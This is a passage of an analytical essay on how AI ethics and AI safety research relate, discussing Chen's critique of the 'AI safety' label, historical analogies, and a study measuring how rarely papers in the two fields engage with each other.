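A better argument for a narrow field is that people with different skills should work on different problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, excludes structural risks on the grounds that no single technical solution is likely to deal with most of them, and that people outside engineering may need to help decide what would count as a solution. This is reasonable for a technical report if somebody else works on those risks. It also shows that engineers can set aside structural risk as easily as structural injustice, even though the idea of structural risk came from safety research.

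### What happens to demands for justice

Critics of power have the opposite worry, that AI safety would absorb and weaken their cause. Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wrote *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* just after President Biden signed an executive order that covered both discrimination and the most advanced AI models. Vice President Kamala Harris had defined AI safety to include threats to both humanity and vulnerable people. Chen thought this definition was clever politics but feared that it would limit what reformers could ask for.

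Chen draws on *The First Civil Right*, in which the political scientist Naomi Murakawa examines American policy after the Second World War. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this protection as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this description made police violence look acceptable as long as officers followed the rules. Reformers then asked for better-run police forces and fairer procedures, and found it hard to challenge the punishments themselves.

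Chen expects something similar with AI. Suppose a warehouse uses AI to track its workers' every movement. An auditor can check whether the software is accurate and works equally well for everyone. If it passes, the company can call its surveillance safe, and the workers may find it harder to argue that nobody should be watching them so closely.

Roytburg and Miller recommend testing whether a model can resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while also treating different groups fairly. Such a test could be useful for revealing conflicts between the two aims, but it would assess only the model. A company whose model passed could still race its rivals or monitor its staff.

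One reply to Chen is that the historical comparison is only one case, and that America's prison population began its steep rise in the 1970s, long after Truman left office, for reasons that historians still debate. Another is that demands for safety have sometimes helped people with little power. After a fire killed 146 workers at the Triangle garment factory in New York in 1911, the demand for safe buildings helped reformers win greater control over employers. The state passed dozens of laws on factory conditions and limited women's working week to 54 hours.

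Audits can also give critics evidence, as the hospital study did. Chen praises people who reduce bias and protect privacy, and does not object to making AI safe, but does object to a political label that limits reformers to asking for audits. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, leaving little time to test Chen's prediction.

### What researchers do in practice

The revised version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study is the best evidence of how often researchers combine the two fields. For ethics, the study uses every paper from two conferences since 2018. No comparable conference exists for safety alone, so the researchers added work from 35 laboratories and individuals to an existing collection of safety papers.

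One of the researchers read only the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk or remedy. A language model then read the full texts, where available, and scored how closely each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores it or barely engages with it** | 96.0% | 94.8% |
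| **Rejects its way of seeing the problem** | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| **Places both fields' concerns side by side** | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| **Engages closely and combines their ideas** | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Only 59 of more than 3,500 papers fall into the last group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the attitude behind the first group as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show this. A researcher who writes about making image software more reliable may have no reason to discuss ethics.

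The percentages also make the scores look more certain than they are. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the researchers adopting the model's reasoning rather than reaching the same view independently.

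No second reader checked the categories based on titles and abstracts. The study may also miss debates on internet forums, where Critch and Krueger published their arguments about structural risk. It found "injustice" only in the ethics papers, but a safety researcher could discuss the same problem as "concentration of power". Conversely, the growing similarity between the two literatures may overstate how much they share, because two papers can use similar language while relying on different theories.

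The two fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the 59 combined papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that barely engage with the other field. The most common theme in the three smaller groups is what tests of an AI system can establish, which appears in about three quarters of their papers. Researchers in both fields doubt that benchmarks measure what their makers claim, and Branford and Kraft have applied Young's theory to this subject. But none of the 59 papers studies how to make AI systems resist attacks, a common topic in safety research. Papers that engage with the other field seem to mention discrimination as a risk more often but contribute methods for reducing it less often, though these differences could be due to chance.

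Competition is a more promising subject for combining the two structural ideas. Between 14% and 16% of the papers in each of the three smaller groups discuss it, and they largely agree that racing weakens precautions. They disagree mainly about whether companies and governments could make believable promises to cooperate and enforce them. Only six papers in those groups consider whether AI systems that are safe individually will also be safe together.
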